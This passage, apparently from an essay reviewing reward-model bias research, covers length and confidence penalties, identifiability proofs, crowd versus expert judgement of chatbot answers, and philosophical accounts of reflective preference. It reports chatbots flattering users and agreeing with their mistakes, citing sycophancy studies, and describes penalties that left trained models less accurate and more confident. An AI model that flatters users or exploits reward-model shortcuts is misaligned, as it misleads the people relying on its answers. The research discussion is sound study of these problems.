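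When short complete answers are rare, the two effects can be separated in principle, but doing so takes far more data. If one comparison in 200 sets a short complete answer against a long complete one, only 50 of 10,000 comparisons give direct evidence about length. The estimate for length then has a margin of error of about 0.55 points, which is large next to a total of 0.85.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They picked the winning answers with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on the texts and the winners. The two scores were uncorrelated in some training sets and had a strong positive correlation in others. They tested the models on answers whose scores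 had either the same correlation as in training or a negative one.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A formula made the choices, so these results contain no human error. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is the most realistic. A developer who tested only on answers like those in training would see accuracy fall by less than two points from the top row to the bottom, and would probably miss the problem.

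Overlap is harder to achieve when people write their own questions, as Arena's visitors do. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, and they both get and prefer answers full of jargon. The dataset then contains few cases of experts judging answers without jargon or lay people judging answers with it. The researchers simulated a similar case with one group that judged helpfulness and another that judged harmlessness, each on its own kind of question. When the groups' questions didn't overlap at all, three reward models predicted each group's choices on the other group's questions with less than 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

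When a dataset lacks overlap, a developer can write the missing answers to create matched pairs. For example, annotators might compare a short, complete answer with a padded version of it. If they prefer the padded one, the developer learns that they respond to length itself, but not whether they like long answers or wrongly assume that the longer one contains more.

### What a proof of identifiability assumes

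*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, the non-spurious features behind people's preferences are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely, apart from reversible changes in how they are represented. A reward model trained on those features alone would then be free of the bias.

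In one version of the proof, the developer first names a spurious attribute, such as length. The theorem assumes that a text is produced by hidden features, and it classes those that are statistically independent of length as "bias-free" and the rest as spurious. If changes in length affect the spurious features strongly enough, the bias-free ones can be recovered. The normative assumption is the developer's decision to name length as spurious, which may exclude more than she intends. Coverage is not independent of length, so it also counts as spurious, and the reward model loses it along with the padding.

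The other version uses several annotators and doesn't require anyone to name the attribute. Each annotator responds to some of the hidden features, and their reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of those features. If the annotators are varied enough, the data are enough to identify the features they all respond to. To conclude that these are the non-spurious features, Ng and colleagues also assume that every annotator responds to every non-spurious feature and that no spurious feature influences all of them. They acknowledge that both assumptions are necessary, because a spurious feature that influenced every annotator would look just like a true cause.

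Three annotators might all care about accuracy and trust a firm tone, while only one of them likes lists. Because the method keeps the features they share, it would keep the firm tone, which misleads all three, and drop the lists, which are one person's harmless taste. Separating shared influences from unshared ones would be useful if people mostly shared their values but not their mistakes. That seems unlikely for confidence, because people in psychologists' experiments readily trusted confident advisers when they had no record of the advisers' past accuracy.

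*Reward Bias Substitution* adds that the theorem depends on an assumed causal structure, which preference data can't confirm. The proof is still valid, and it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it reaches a unique answer by adding assumptions about which influences count.

### A correction that passes its test

Suppose a developer decides that length is spurious, corrects her reward model, and wants to check the result. The usual check is a fixed test set of questions and answers, such as RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on such a set can show whether the correction worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

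The reason is that the correction takes effect later, when a language model trains against the new scores and starts to write different answers. Those answers depend on how the language model wrote to begin with. The paper illustrates this with a simplified model in which answers vary in length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives points for all three, but only quality matters for the true reward. Removing the points for length then has these effects on the trained model's answers:

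change in average confidence = −ρ × a / β

change in average true reward = −σ × a × w / β

Here a is the weight of length, w is the weight of quality, and β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the starting model's answers, ρ is the correlation between length and confidence, and σ is the correlation between length and quality. In the table, a, w and β are all 1.

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
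| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with some bias shifted to confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful shift of the bias to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Training a language model without the reward for length makes it worse if its longer answers tend to be better, and makes it sound more confident if its shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in each case, so the test scores are too.

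This proves that such scores can't guarantee success, but not that they are useless. The paper cites an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the results of optimising against them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when a language model was trained on its scores. A fixed test set therefore gives a fair idea of which reward models are better, but a developer can't rely on it to tell whether she has removed a particular bias or moved it.

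### A length penalty and its side effects

The same paper reports an experiment with real models. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a widely used reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four copies at each setting, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. On TriviaQA, the model's output also included an estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

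| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strongest penalty, the model gave shorter answers and was more confident but much less accurate on the open questions. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The multiple-choice exam showed no harm.

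*Reward Bias Substitution* interprets this as a shift of the bias from length to confidence. The interpretation is reasonable, because other research has found that reward models favour confident answers, and a model under pressure to be brief can shorten its answers by cutting hedges. But the researchers didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the model being wrong more often. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 29 to 52 per cent at the strongest penalty.

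One could equally call the result an overcorrection. Ordinary training had added 12 tokens to the average answer, and the strongest penalty removed 34, which left answers shorter than before training. The milder penalty returned the length to roughly its starting point, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How much to remove

Overcorrection is easiest to see where a cue is useful up to a point. Suppose readers are best served by 200 words about a sore throat. An uncorrected reward model trains a language model to write 300, and the full correction reduces this to 50. The answers are then 150 words too short, whereas without correction they were 100 words too long. If length falls in proportion to the strength of the correction, a correction at 40 per cent strength would have produced 200 words. But if readers are best served by 350 words, any correction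 makes the answers worse.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends trying the correction at several strengths. If some partial strength improves the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the developer has probably removed something that carried real information, and adjusting the strength will not restore it. The test is sensible, but it shows how much of the correction to keep, not whether the cue was spurious, since readers in the example do want some length. It also requires measuring quality at every strength.

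A correction can overshoot even when its own diagnostic shows improvement. The researchers re-tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length across a whole set of answers and subtracts the trend. On a set of general questions, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. They then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same question, so only differences among those answers mattered. After the correction, all four of the newer reward models tended to score longer answers to the same question lower, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The harm was mostly slight. On school maths problems, the share of correct picks fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

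### What thirty papers measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 papers on correcting reward models and similar training methods for what each one measured afterward. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of the five the drop appeared only when the researchers re-tested the methods. Twelve others reported that answers improved, but did not measure enough other cues to show that the bias hadn't moved to one of them. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a language model's answers. None measured how confident the answers had become.

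The survey's conclusion that no paper can certify success is less serious than it sounds, because it applies a requirement that the survey itself had only just introduced. The failures are more informative. For example, when Bu and colleagues trained a language model against their reward model with length-balanced data, its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. GPT-4o preferred these answers in only 25 per cent of comparisons and rejected them in 45 per cent.

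Testing the trained model's own answers solves the problem with fixed test sets. A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the answers written with and without the correction on the true reward and every spurious cue on her list. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by exactly these quantities. The bias can still shift unnoticed to a cue that is not on her list.

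Researchers also have to choose what counts as the true reward. In the length experiment, they chose accuracy on TriviaQA, and by that measure the strongest penalty did serious damage. If they had chosen accuracy on MMLU, they would have found no damage. Annotators who trust a firm tone might even have voted for the shorter, surer answers that the penalty produced.

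## Expert judgement as the standard

Suppose annotators choose the firm sore-throat answer over a hedged version in 70 per cent of cases, and doctors choose it in 40 per cent. The doctors can check the medical claims, while the annotators can't. If both groups want accurate advice, the most likely explanation is that the firm tone misled the annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the firm answer scores 0.85 points above the hedged one based on the annotators' choices, and 0.41 points below it based on the doctors'. A reward model that has learned the annotators' preference therefore overvalues the firm tone by about 1.25 points, even though it matches the annotators' choices perfectly.

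This argument can show that a cue misled people even where they had good reason to trust it. It works only if the doctors checked the answers and want the same thing from an answer as the annotators do. The second condition is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it is much safer when the doctors are judging factual errors than when they are judging layout.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

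Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers with more careful judges. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In four of five conditions, they added a hidden instruction about style. The four instructions were to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use simple words, as if for a child; and to use long words and technical terms.

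This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The second group had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also marked errors in a subset of 300 answers and treated their own judgements as the expert ones. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

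| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

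Crowdworkers found far fewer factual errors than the researchers in every condition, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found only a third as many. The crowdworkers apparently took assertiveness as a sign of accuracy, although the assertive answers were, if anything, less accurate.

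The cautious answers tended to be shorter than the assertive ones and to make fewer claims, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The better evidence is therefore the gap between the two groups of judges, which grew from 5 to 22 points. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a change this large about three times in a hundred.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but the difference could easily be chance, since their percentages correspond to 11 errors in 59 complex answers and 15 in 60 simple ones. The crowdworkers' counts hardly differed between the two. If complex language really was a sign of accuracy here, the crowdworkers neglected it, and a reward model trained on their error judgements would give it too little weight. Expert judgement can thus reveal underused cues as well as overused ones.

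The "experts" in this experiment had no special knowledge of the topics. Their main advantage was that they took more care. They also knew the hypothesis, so Hosking and colleagues concede that the expert ratings are not strictly unbiased. The counting method probably also widened the gap between the experts' error counts and the crowdworkers'. Four crowdworkers judged each answer and the most common verdict was recorded, so an error that only one of them noticed was not counted. This could lower the crowdworkers' count in every row, but it doesn't explain why their count fell as the experts' rose.

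Another test suggests how tone can affect judgements about facts. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the mismatch doesn't make an answer's facts less true. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts, and a good impression from a firm tone may do so in the same way.

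In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji deliberately added flaws to answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge them. They found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Patients and doctors reading the same answers

Medical researchers have often asked lay people and doctors to judge the same answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a site where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Lay people who didn't know the source called 95 per cent of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87 per cent of its low-accuracy answers, and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers.

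An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so the label makes the group sound worse than it was. The doctors' answers that Shekar and colleagues print also contain typing errors and clipped phrases, which may have lowered lay readers' ratings of them.

Lay people can sometimes detect bad medical advice, and when they can, experts have less to correct. In *But it sounded confident*, between 62 and 87 per cent of 115 participants agreed that accurate advice from a chatbot was accurate. Only 27 per cent agreed that an inaccurate answer about chest pain was accurate, and only 22 per cent agreed that an inaccurate answer about a rash was.

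Doctors and patients can disagree about accuracy while agreeing about completeness. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists and three patients compared ChatGPT's answers to 263 questions with those in a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, without being told which was which. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, but the specialists found the book's more accurate. The average accuracy scores across all six raters were almost equal (4.11 and 4.12 out of 5), so the patients must have leaned the other way. On empathy, the patients preferred the book and the specialists saw no difference.

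If the specialists are right, the patients may have mistaken fullness for accuracy. Across all ratings, the scores for fullness and accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. But each group had only three people, and the specialists were also co-authors of the study. They may have recognised the book's answers, since the book came partly from a hospital where members of the team work.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated ChatGPT best for accuracy and completeness. The lay people rated all three about equally, but they were judging ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. It isn't a mistake to find a less accurate answer just as easy to follow. Equal trust in answers of unequal accuracy would be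 stronger evidence of a mistake, but the results on trust were mixed. For Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings.

Experts may also notice more in an answer than factual errors. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both versions were more soothing than the default reply. The friend version more often endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame, while the therapist version more often suggested another way of seeing them. Lay raters found the two about equally helpful.

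When two clinically trained raters both found endorsement in a reply, a majority of lay raters found it only 60 per cent of the time. When a reply contained no endorsement, the lay majority correctly found none 86 per cent of the time. If 30 of 100 replies contained endorsement, lay raters would flag about 28, nearly the right total, but they would miss 12 of the 30, and about 10 of their flags would be false alarms. Comparing total error counts, as Hosking and colleagues did, can therefore understate how often lay judges are wrong.

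The clinical raters could identify endorsement, but this does not show whether the endorsement harmed the person. Chi and colleagues call escalation plausible but did not measure it.

### Experts who do not check

A programmer may know enough to find an error and still miss it. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Poor explanations shown with the assertions could make them less accurate and more confident. If these programmers had been the reference standard, a reward model could have learned to reward plausible explanations of wrong code.

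Programmers also respond to presentation. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) describes an experiment with 173 programmers in which some of the AI-suggested code had explanatory comments. Programmers stayed closer to the suggested code when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. Expertise alone therefore doesn't make people indifferent to a cue, though these programmers weren't necessarily misled, because comments can make code easier to understand and check.

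A full check can reveal faults that experts miss at first glance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes language models attempting the exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. The exam includes writing a judgment. The expert jury first thought the judgments looked formally correct, but after marking them gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. Ordinary users often don't check beyond their first impression. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found Reddit users acting on AI legal advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

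Experts can have biases that lay people lack. When physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study knew which answers came from AI, they rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers. A separate group of physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy. A developer who uses experts as the standard should therefore hide the source of each answer from them and ask them to name the errors they find.

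### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree even when they check carefully. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, using shared criteria. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and close to 0 when scores barely depend on the reply being rated. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum.

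The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply is most dangerous. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. One psychiatrist might give a reply that only refers the person to a crisis line 5 out of 5, and another might give it 1. Its average would be 3, the same as a mediocre reply that both rate 3. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the two replies as equally good, although each psychiatrist thinks one is better than the other.

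More raters make the average steadier, but they don't remove this problem. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between individual raters is ρ = 0.2, the average score of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71. This gain is useful if the raters' differences are noise. If the differences come from different philosophies, the average is a reliable measure of a compromise, and a panel with another mix of philosophies could give a different result.

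Experts agree more when they judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked written answers to clinical questions, and combining their verdicts settled most cases. Experts may also agree about particular faults even when their scores differ. The counselling experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) agreed poorly on scores, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.26, but in their comments they repeatedly criticised shallow reflection of the client's feelings. Language models judging the same sessions often rewarded a respectful tone and a coherent structure instead.

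Experts do not agree more easily on style than on substance. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts had an agreement of 0.53 on empathy and 0.28 on fluency. Part of that difference may be statistical, because measures that correct for chance give low values when nearly all the texts are fluent.

### Experts' tastes and beginners' needs

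Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagined medical experts who like answers full of jargon. *MedArena* (2026) has real votes from clinicians comparing chatbots' answers to medical questions. Bold text and lists were significantly associated with winning. Preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length no longer mattered once the analysis controlled for the other features and each chatbot's strength.

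Clinicians thus seem to like lists, as other people did in Arena's style control analysis and the matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. This weakens the suspicion that lists appeal only to people who can't judge the content, but a busy clinician may also take a tidy list as a sign of careful work. A similar doubt applies to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), in which both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists. The two groups might share a standard, or both might be swayed by polished prose.

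Experts also read an answer with knowledge that its intended reader lacks. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers 5.00 out of 5 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them 2.10 for comprehensibility and 2.50 for trust. The expert scores did not vary, so they may reflect the use of the physicians' answers as the benchmark. The patients' low scores are still a problem for anyone who wants experts to decide what makes an explanation clear.

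People can share criteria and still choose differently. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026) cites a study by Lee and Song in which teachers and sixth-grade pupils compared AI-written and human-written explanations of programming concepts. Both groups looked for clarity and relatability but preferred different explanations.

Users may also dislike what experts recommend. For *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 health coaches, who stressed understanding a client's goals and motives, and then built five coaching chatbots. One chatbot followed this advice by asking question after question, and only 3 per cent of the 31 users ranked it first or second. Another had the same expert instructions but made timely recommendations, and 61 per cent ranked it first or second. When three of the coaches rated the transcripts, their agreement with the users was 0.48 on goal-setting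 and 0.25 on motivational style. Users tended to be less satisfied when asked about their motives, though such questions may still help people reach their goals.

### What a doctor can settle about a sore throat

A doctor can point out that the long answer is wrong to be certain about a virus, and that the plain answer dangerously omits warning signs. The annotator has reason to accept both corrections because they bear on what she wanted to know. In cases like this, an expert's disagreement is good evidence that a cue misled the crowd.

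Medical training helps a doctor much less in deciding whether the remedies should be a numbered list or a paragraph, or whether the answer should sound warm or brisk. It helps partly with length. She knows which facts a patient can't safely do without, but some patients want only those and others want to know why antibiotics don't work on viruses. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers. A doctor who finds that detail tedious is expressing a personal preference.

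Likewise, the doctor can judge whether an answer's tone conveys the right degree of certainty, but she has no special authority on whether it sounds friendly.

One could therefore let experts mark errors and omissions, and use annotators' choices where the experts judge two answers equally sound. Suppose annotators choose the firmer of two answers in 70 out of 100 pairs. In 40 of the 100 pairs, doctors find an error in the firmer answer that the other avoids. Annotators choose the firmer answer in 26 of these, and the doctors' notes give a reason to overturn those choices. In the other 60 pairs, the doctors find both answers equally sound, and annotators choose the firmer one in 44.

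Those 44 choices could reflect a harmless preference for a firm tone. They could also come from the same misplaced trust as the 26 choices, and have done no harm only because neither answer was wrong. A reward model trained on the 60 pairs would give firm answers about one extra point, even when they contained errors, so the penalty for an error would have to be larger than that. The doctors can't tell which explanation is right, because their notes cover the answers and not what the annotators wanted from the tone.

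## What people prefer on reflection as the standard

The annotators might be able to say what they wanted from the tone if they had the facts and time to think. By this standard, a person's preference for a cue is a mistake if she would drop the preference when informed and thinking clearly, and a taste if she would keep it. A reward model takes a shortcut when it gives the cue more weight than people would on reflection.

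Flattery is a natural test of this standard. Suppose a woman plans to open a bakery and asks a chatbot for its opinion. It gives her two answers. In the first, it calls the plan inspired and tells her that she has thought of every cost. In the second, it politely points out that her spreadsheet includes rent only for the first six months. She chooses the first. She may have taken the praise as a sign that the plan is sound, or she may know that chatbots praise most plans and enjoy it anyway. She may also enjoy the praise but wish that she didn't.

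### Early findings on sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to the user's views. They also analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public preference dataset and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer annotators had chosen.

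Another experiment used 266 misconceptions to compare an answer that agreed with the user's mistake with two truthful answers, one that only corrected the mistake and one that also explained it. The reward model used in training Claude 2 preferred the answer that agreed with the user to the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It still preferred that answer to the explained correction 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

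These results fit the idea that people choose agreement partly because they can't see the error. But the explained correction was also fuller and more useful, and people might prefer it for those reasons. A direct test of reflection would keep both answers the same, explain the error separately and ask the same people to choose again.

### Informed desires and higher-order desires

Philosophers developed the idea of reflective preference as an account of what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, without being swayed by prestige, rewards or value-laden language. If the bakery owner reminded herself often enough that the chatbot praises nearly every plan, her wish for its praise might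 fade. Brandt would call the wish irrational if it faded and rational if it survived, even if other people found it sad.

A desire can also fade when a person thinks vividly about the facts, even if the desire was not a mistake. Dwelling on the details of digestion might put someone off a good dinner, but few people would say she had been wrong to want it.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

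The adviser can want things for her actual self that she wouldn't enjoy in her own position. A fully informed bakery owner would have no use for encouragement, because she would already know how the bakery will turn out. She might still want her actual self to get some, knowing that she gives up easily. Reflection could therefore support some flattery, and a developer who assumes it would rule out all flattery may overcorrect.

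David Sobel (1994) doubts that full information can produce a single piece of advice. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one changes how she would react to the other. If she forgets each life before trying the next, someone still has to combine the separate verdicts. Connie Rosati (1995) adds that taking in so much information might change a person to the point where her advice would carry no authority for the person she was before.

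Choosing between two chatbot answers requires much less information than choosing between lives, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale. An annotator who has read thousands of flattering answers knows more about flattery than a first-time user does, but she may also be tired of it. Her dislike could come from what she has learned about empty praise or from having read so much of it, and only the first gives the first-time user a reason to share her dislike.

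None of this covers the person who fully understands the praise, enjoys it and wishes she didn't. Harry Frankfurt described her situation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have higher-order desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The bakery owner may likewise want to hear praise but also want to be someone who chooses criticism. More facts would not change her choice, so a test based only on information would count her liking for praise as a taste, even though she doesn't see it that way.

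Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should have special authority. The bakery owner's disapproval of praise might come from a strict upbringing that she would reject if she thought about it. Her disapproval can reasonably count as evidence against the preference, but it shouldn't settle the question.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

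Economists have a similar problem when people's choices conflict, because they normally infer what is good for people from what they choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", meaning a circumstance that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore. Examples are the time of the choice and the label on a default option. Their rule is roughly:

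x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

If the bakery owner always chooses the flattering answer, this rule ranks it as better for her. If she chooses it in the evening but chooses the critical answer in the morning, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps in the ranking. They prove that under weak assumptions the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that no other criterion draws more distinctions without overruling some choice.

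The word "never" is a problem for preference data because people make slips. Someone who prefers criticism but clicks on the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 choices, and the rule then no longer applies. To use it with annotators, a developer would have to replace "never" with something like "no more often than slips would explain", which reintroduces an assumption about how people err.

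Bernheim and Rangel also need to separate the features of an option from the conditions of choosing it. One test they suggest is to ask what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car, while the time at which the person picks it is a condition of choice. By this test, an answer's position on the screen is a condition of choice, but flattery is part of the answer, because the user will read the praise whoever selected the answer. The rule therefore lets a developer ignore screen position but not flattery.

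### When a choice rests on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out suspect choices before applying the rule. In 2016 Bernheim set out a test for which choices to leave out. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person chose on the basis of a view of the options and their consequences that conflicts with the information available to her.
2. She would choose another of the available options in a setting where that misunderstanding didn't occur.

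His example is Norma, who has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas best, so she takes the yellow box. She has misunderstood her options, but her choice was a mistake only if she would have taken the apples after looking again. If she likes pears better than apples, she made the right choice for the wrong reason.

The bakery owner's choice meets the first condition if she believed the flattering answer had checked her costs, since her own spreadsheet shows the missing rent. It meets the second if she would have picked the critical answer had she noticed. If she knew the praise was empty and enjoyed it anyway, she misunderstood nothing and her choice stands.

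The phrase "available to her" makes Bernheim's test narrower than Railton's. If the city is about to close her street for a year and hasn't told anyone, an informed adviser would want her to know, but choosing without knowing doesn't conflict with any information she had. Similarly, on a strict reading of Bernheim's wording, an annotator who trusts a false claim she couldn't check makes no mistake, even though she would choose differently if she knew it was false. Railton's wider test seems more useful for training a reward model, because the developer wants good answers and isn't trying to judge the annotator's reasoning.

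Bernheim doesn't accept regret alone as evidence. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may just have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have chosen the apples, she has identified both the misunderstanding and its effect on her choice. Similarly, the bakery owner's "I wish I'd picked the other answer" is weak evidence. "I thought it had checked my figures" is much stronger.

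Bernheim is also wary of preferences that never show up in people's choices. If a man never orders salad, an economist could claim that he prefers it but always orders something else out of habit. Bernheim would want to see at least one setting in which the man orders it. A developer who believes that people don't really want flattery should be able to describe conditions under which they stop choosing it.

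### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Correcting the errors is supposed to reveal stable and consistent preferences, but psychology gives no reason to think such preferences exist.

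In one of their examples, an experiment on coffee mugs, students who had to choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug asked for $7.12 to sell it. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so something is wrong with the pair of valuations, but it doesn't follow that either figure is the error.

They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but his reasons may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making any error of reasoning, so his choice can also depend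 on the display.

The bakery owner could be in SuperReasoner's position. She may value both encouragement and candour and understand exactly what each answer offers, yet have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Her choice would then depend on her mood even after her beliefs were corrected.

The objection is weaker when the person has a clear aim and the cue misleads her about what serves it. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that someone who buys the same electricity at a higher price has probably made a mistake. If the bakery owner only wanted to know whether her figures added up, the praise misled her in much the same way.

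Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book defended purification, replied in 2016 that it doesn't require an inner agent. He describes someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge afterwards. From these facts, he argues, we can infer that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, whatever her mental processes are. This seems right for his example, where her knowledge, concern and regret all point to fruit, but SuperReasoner is a difficulty because nothing about him points clearly to either food.

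Another defence relies on structural rationality, a notion developed largely by the philosopher John Broome. It concerns whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, not how she arrived at them. On this view, her purified preferences are those she would have after the smallest change that made all her attitudes fit together. This definition only requires comparing her actual attitudes with a more coherent set, so it doesn't assume a hidden reasoner.

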